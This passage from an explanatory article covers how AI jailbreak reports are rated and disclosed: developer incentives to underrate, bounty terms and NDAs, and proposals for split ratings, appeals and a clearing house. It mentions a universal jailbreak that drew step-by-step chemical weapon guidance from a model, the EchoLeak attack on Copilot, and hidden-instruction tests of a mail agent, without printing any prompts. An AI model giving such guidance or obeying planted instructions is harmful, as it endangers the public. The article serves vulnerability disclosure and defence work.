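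| A government body | Threats to the country, including secret intelligence | Supporting a national industry | Avoiding blame for an attack it failed to prevent |

Developers currently do most of the rating of reported jailbreaks. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper, who reports jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, criticize this practice in detail. They write that developers often use unpublished criteria, and that one developer may barely react to a jailbreak that another rates as most severe. Developers have a reason to play down jailbreaks because they like to say that their models have withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue the developer for negligence.

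OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, so a researcher who thinks a rating is too low can't show the evidence to anyone else. By contrast, Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit without signing such an agreement, publish after settling the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers.

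Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, so he had no severity rating to challenge. A single unanswered email may mean only that the inbox was badly run.

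Barton-Cooper and Gleave have interests of their own. Researchers who submit jailbreaks benefit from higher ratings, and FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. Their descriptions of the programmes' terms are stronger evidence than their claim that developers systematically underrate jailbreaks, because the terms are easy to check. To test that claim, independent experts would have to re-rate a sample of submissions without knowing the developers' ratings.

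Vendors sometimes give a higher rating than outside scorers do. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, the attack on its Copilot assistant, higher than the National Vulnerability Database did. But Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the details became public, so a high score did the company little harm. A developer has much more to lose from a high rating that would delay a release.

Giving the whole job to another party would replace one problem with another. A government body has no commercial interest in the result, but it may lack staff, as the backlog at the National Vulnerability Database shows. Officials can also have strong views before seeing the evidence, and in the Fable 5 dispute neither they nor Anthropic were neutral. An outside auditor usually can't see the developer's logs. A company that deploys a model has little reason to worry about harm to strangers.

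Dividing the rating among several parties makes more sense than leaving it to one. The developer can report how often the weakness appears and whether its logs contain signs of misuse. An outside specialist can judge how much the output would help an attacker. The deploying company can say what its agent can access, and a government body can add what it knows about likely attackers. CVSS already divides ratings in part, with its Base and Environmental metrics. This limits how far one party's bias can move the result, though it doesn't remove the bias.

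### Standard reports and independent appeals

Raters can divide the work only if they see the same evidence. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend standard templates for reporting flaws, rules for testers, and legal protection for those who follow the rules in good faith. They also want coordination centres to send each report to everyone it affects. Drawing on a proposal by Longpre and others, they suggest that organisations could subscribe to reports by label. Meta, for example, would receive reports labelled for its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could ask for every report about cybersecurity. The same flaw often affects several models, so a developer that sees it only in its own model may rate its severity too low.

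A good template would have prompted the mail agent's testers to record, in a sentence each, what F2's hidden instruction said and what happened in F6's failed attempts. A report on a behavioural finding should give the number of attempts and successes, what counted as a success, and which person or model judged the attempts, along with details such as the model version and the tools it could reach.

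To check developers' ratings, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and to let reporters appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overrode the expert, one of its leaders would have to approve the decision, and it would appear in published statistics. The developer could still underrate a jailbreak, but doing so repeatedly would damage its reputation.

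In the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would receive reports all year and rate them by one standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time, and allow a limited period for a fix before publication. The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

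A clearing house would have weaknesses too. It would hold working jailbreaks that criminals and hostile governments would want to steal. Under the proposal, the participating developers would pay for the bounties, so the clearing house would have to keep its ratings independent of its funders. It might also be slow when a jailbreak needs a response within hours. An appeals process is cheaper and quicker to start, and its records would show how often independent experts disagree with developers. If they rarely disagreed, there would be less reason to create a new institution to assign ratings.

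### Publishing the parts of a rating

Whoever rates a finding should publish the component ratings and the evidence along with the total. A reader who knows only that X scores 3.2 and Y scores 3.4 would deal with Y first. With the components, a hospital might notice that X involves the loss of a customer's records, apply its own weights, and rank X first.

Components also make disagreements easier to resolve. Two analysts who give the Chrome flaw 8.8 and 7.8 can compare their answers, see that they differ only on Attack Vector, and look up the rule. Comparing answers can also show that two analysts reached the same total for different reasons.

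Ratings built from separate components are also easier to revise when a jailbreak becomes public or rival models catch up. Anyone who can see the original answer for each component can update the one that has changed instead of repeating the whole assessment.

When several people have rated a finding, the report should include the spread of their ratings. Ratings of 2, 3 and 5 have the same average as ratings of 3, 3 and 4, but the wider spread may mean that someone noticed something the others missed, or misunderstood the scale, and it takes only a few minutes to ask the analysts why they disagreed.

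The strongest objection to publishing severity ratings is that attackers read them too. If a developer announces that an unfixed jailbreak is easy to use and produces expert attack code, attackers learn that it is worth looking for. The developer can share the full rating with affected companies and the authorities immediately, and publish it after the fix. Even then, it can withhold the exact prompts and the harmful output, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, while giving the component ratings, the success rate and a general description of the method. Deciding what to publish is harder when a weakness has no fix. An independent expert who has seen the withheld evidence could then at least confirm that the published rating fits it.
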